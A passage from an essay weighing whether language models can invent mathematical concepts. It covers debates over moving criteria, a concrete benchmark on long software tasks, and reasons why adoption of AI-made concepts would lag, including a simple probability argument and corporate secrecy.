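TsviBT dismissed the hidden-city experiment as merely attaching a new name to something the model already knew. Demski said this felt like a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, a phrase that originally referred to people crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. In the same way, a sceptic can define creativity as whatever AI hasn't yet done, and narrow the definition each time a model does something new.

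The charge is sometimes fair, but there can be good reasons to change a criterion. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Then programs beat the best players by searching through huge numbers of moves, and it was right to conclude that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. TsviBT calls this kind of conclusion the "missing update" in discussions of language models. He thinks people noticed that the models were surprisingly capable but didn't conclude that many tasks require surprisingly little general intelligence.

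This reply can be made after every success, so to be convincing it must explain how the model did the task and why that method won't carry over to other tasks. There was such an explanation for chess. For the unit distance disproof, MAA explains that the model persisted with known approaches, but that method may well carry over to other problems.

Loose criteria can mislead optimists too. In a discussion on Putera's page, the user RedMan celebrated an old forecast that within two years an AI would write mathematics that people in the field found interesting. He believed GPT-3.5 had already met this standard, though others disagreed. Six years after the forecast, he thought there was no longer any doubt. Another user replied that he had been right about the direction but wrong about the numbers. They could have settled the matter at the time if "interesting" had meant something definite.

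Cole Wyeth set a standard that leaves much less room for argument than "interesting" does. He doubted short timelines because language models were so bad at acting in the world, for instance when Claude tried to run a vending-machine business. When asked what would change his mind, he said AI completing realistic software tasks that take a skilled person more than 8 to 16 hours, and added that he had offered to bet on it. METR has since estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time, though METR warns that its tests are unreliable at that length. Wyeth could still question whether the tasks are realistic enough.

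TsviBT objects to the demand for criteria like this, since people rightly rely on many judgements that nobody could turn into a fair bet. This is a good answer to anyone who says a claim means nothing without a bet. But someone who makes such a judgement should still accept some way of being found wrong. TsviBT could, for example, agree in advance on five mathematicians and accept their decision on whether a set of AI concepts is as good as people's, without telling them exactly how to decide.

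His record of keeping to his own criteria is mixed. He has asked for concepts comparable to people's since 2023, long before models solved famous problems, so he didn't invent that criterion to dismiss those results. But he later said that his bar for learning from less data should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000 times less instead of 300. He has also suggested in advance that adopted concepts might not mean much. That may be correct, but if he used it after a model had met his bar, Demski would have good reason to complain.

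### Adoption comes late

Any evidence from adoption would come slowly. If a concept takes five years to spread and a developer releases a much better model every six months, the evidence will be about a model that is ten generations old. RAND also expected that it would be hard to tell afterwards how much credit a language model deserved, which could delay a verdict further.

Expert opinion forms much faster than adoption, but even it had trouble keeping up with AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. In January, Daniel Litt judged that models were about at the level of contest problems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* calls that judgement obsolete by May. In February, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models had a week to attempt ten research-level questions and solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.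 Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that in May, Litt called the unit distance disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

The lack of widely adopted concepts made by language models is weak evidence that the newest models can't make them. If a model produced three excellent concepts last year, and only 5% of excellent concepts spread widely within a year, the chance that none has spread yet is 0.95³, or about 86%. A model that can't make concepts would have a 100% chance of the same result, so a year without adoption should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether a model can make them.

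Secrecy lengthens the delay. Outside specialists can't adopt a concept until somebody publishes it, and several of the strongest mathematical results came from models that OpenAI hadn't released. A company whose AI found a better way to think about building AI would have a strong commercial reason to keep it private. The concept could then speed up the company's research for years while the number of outside researchers using it stayed at zero.
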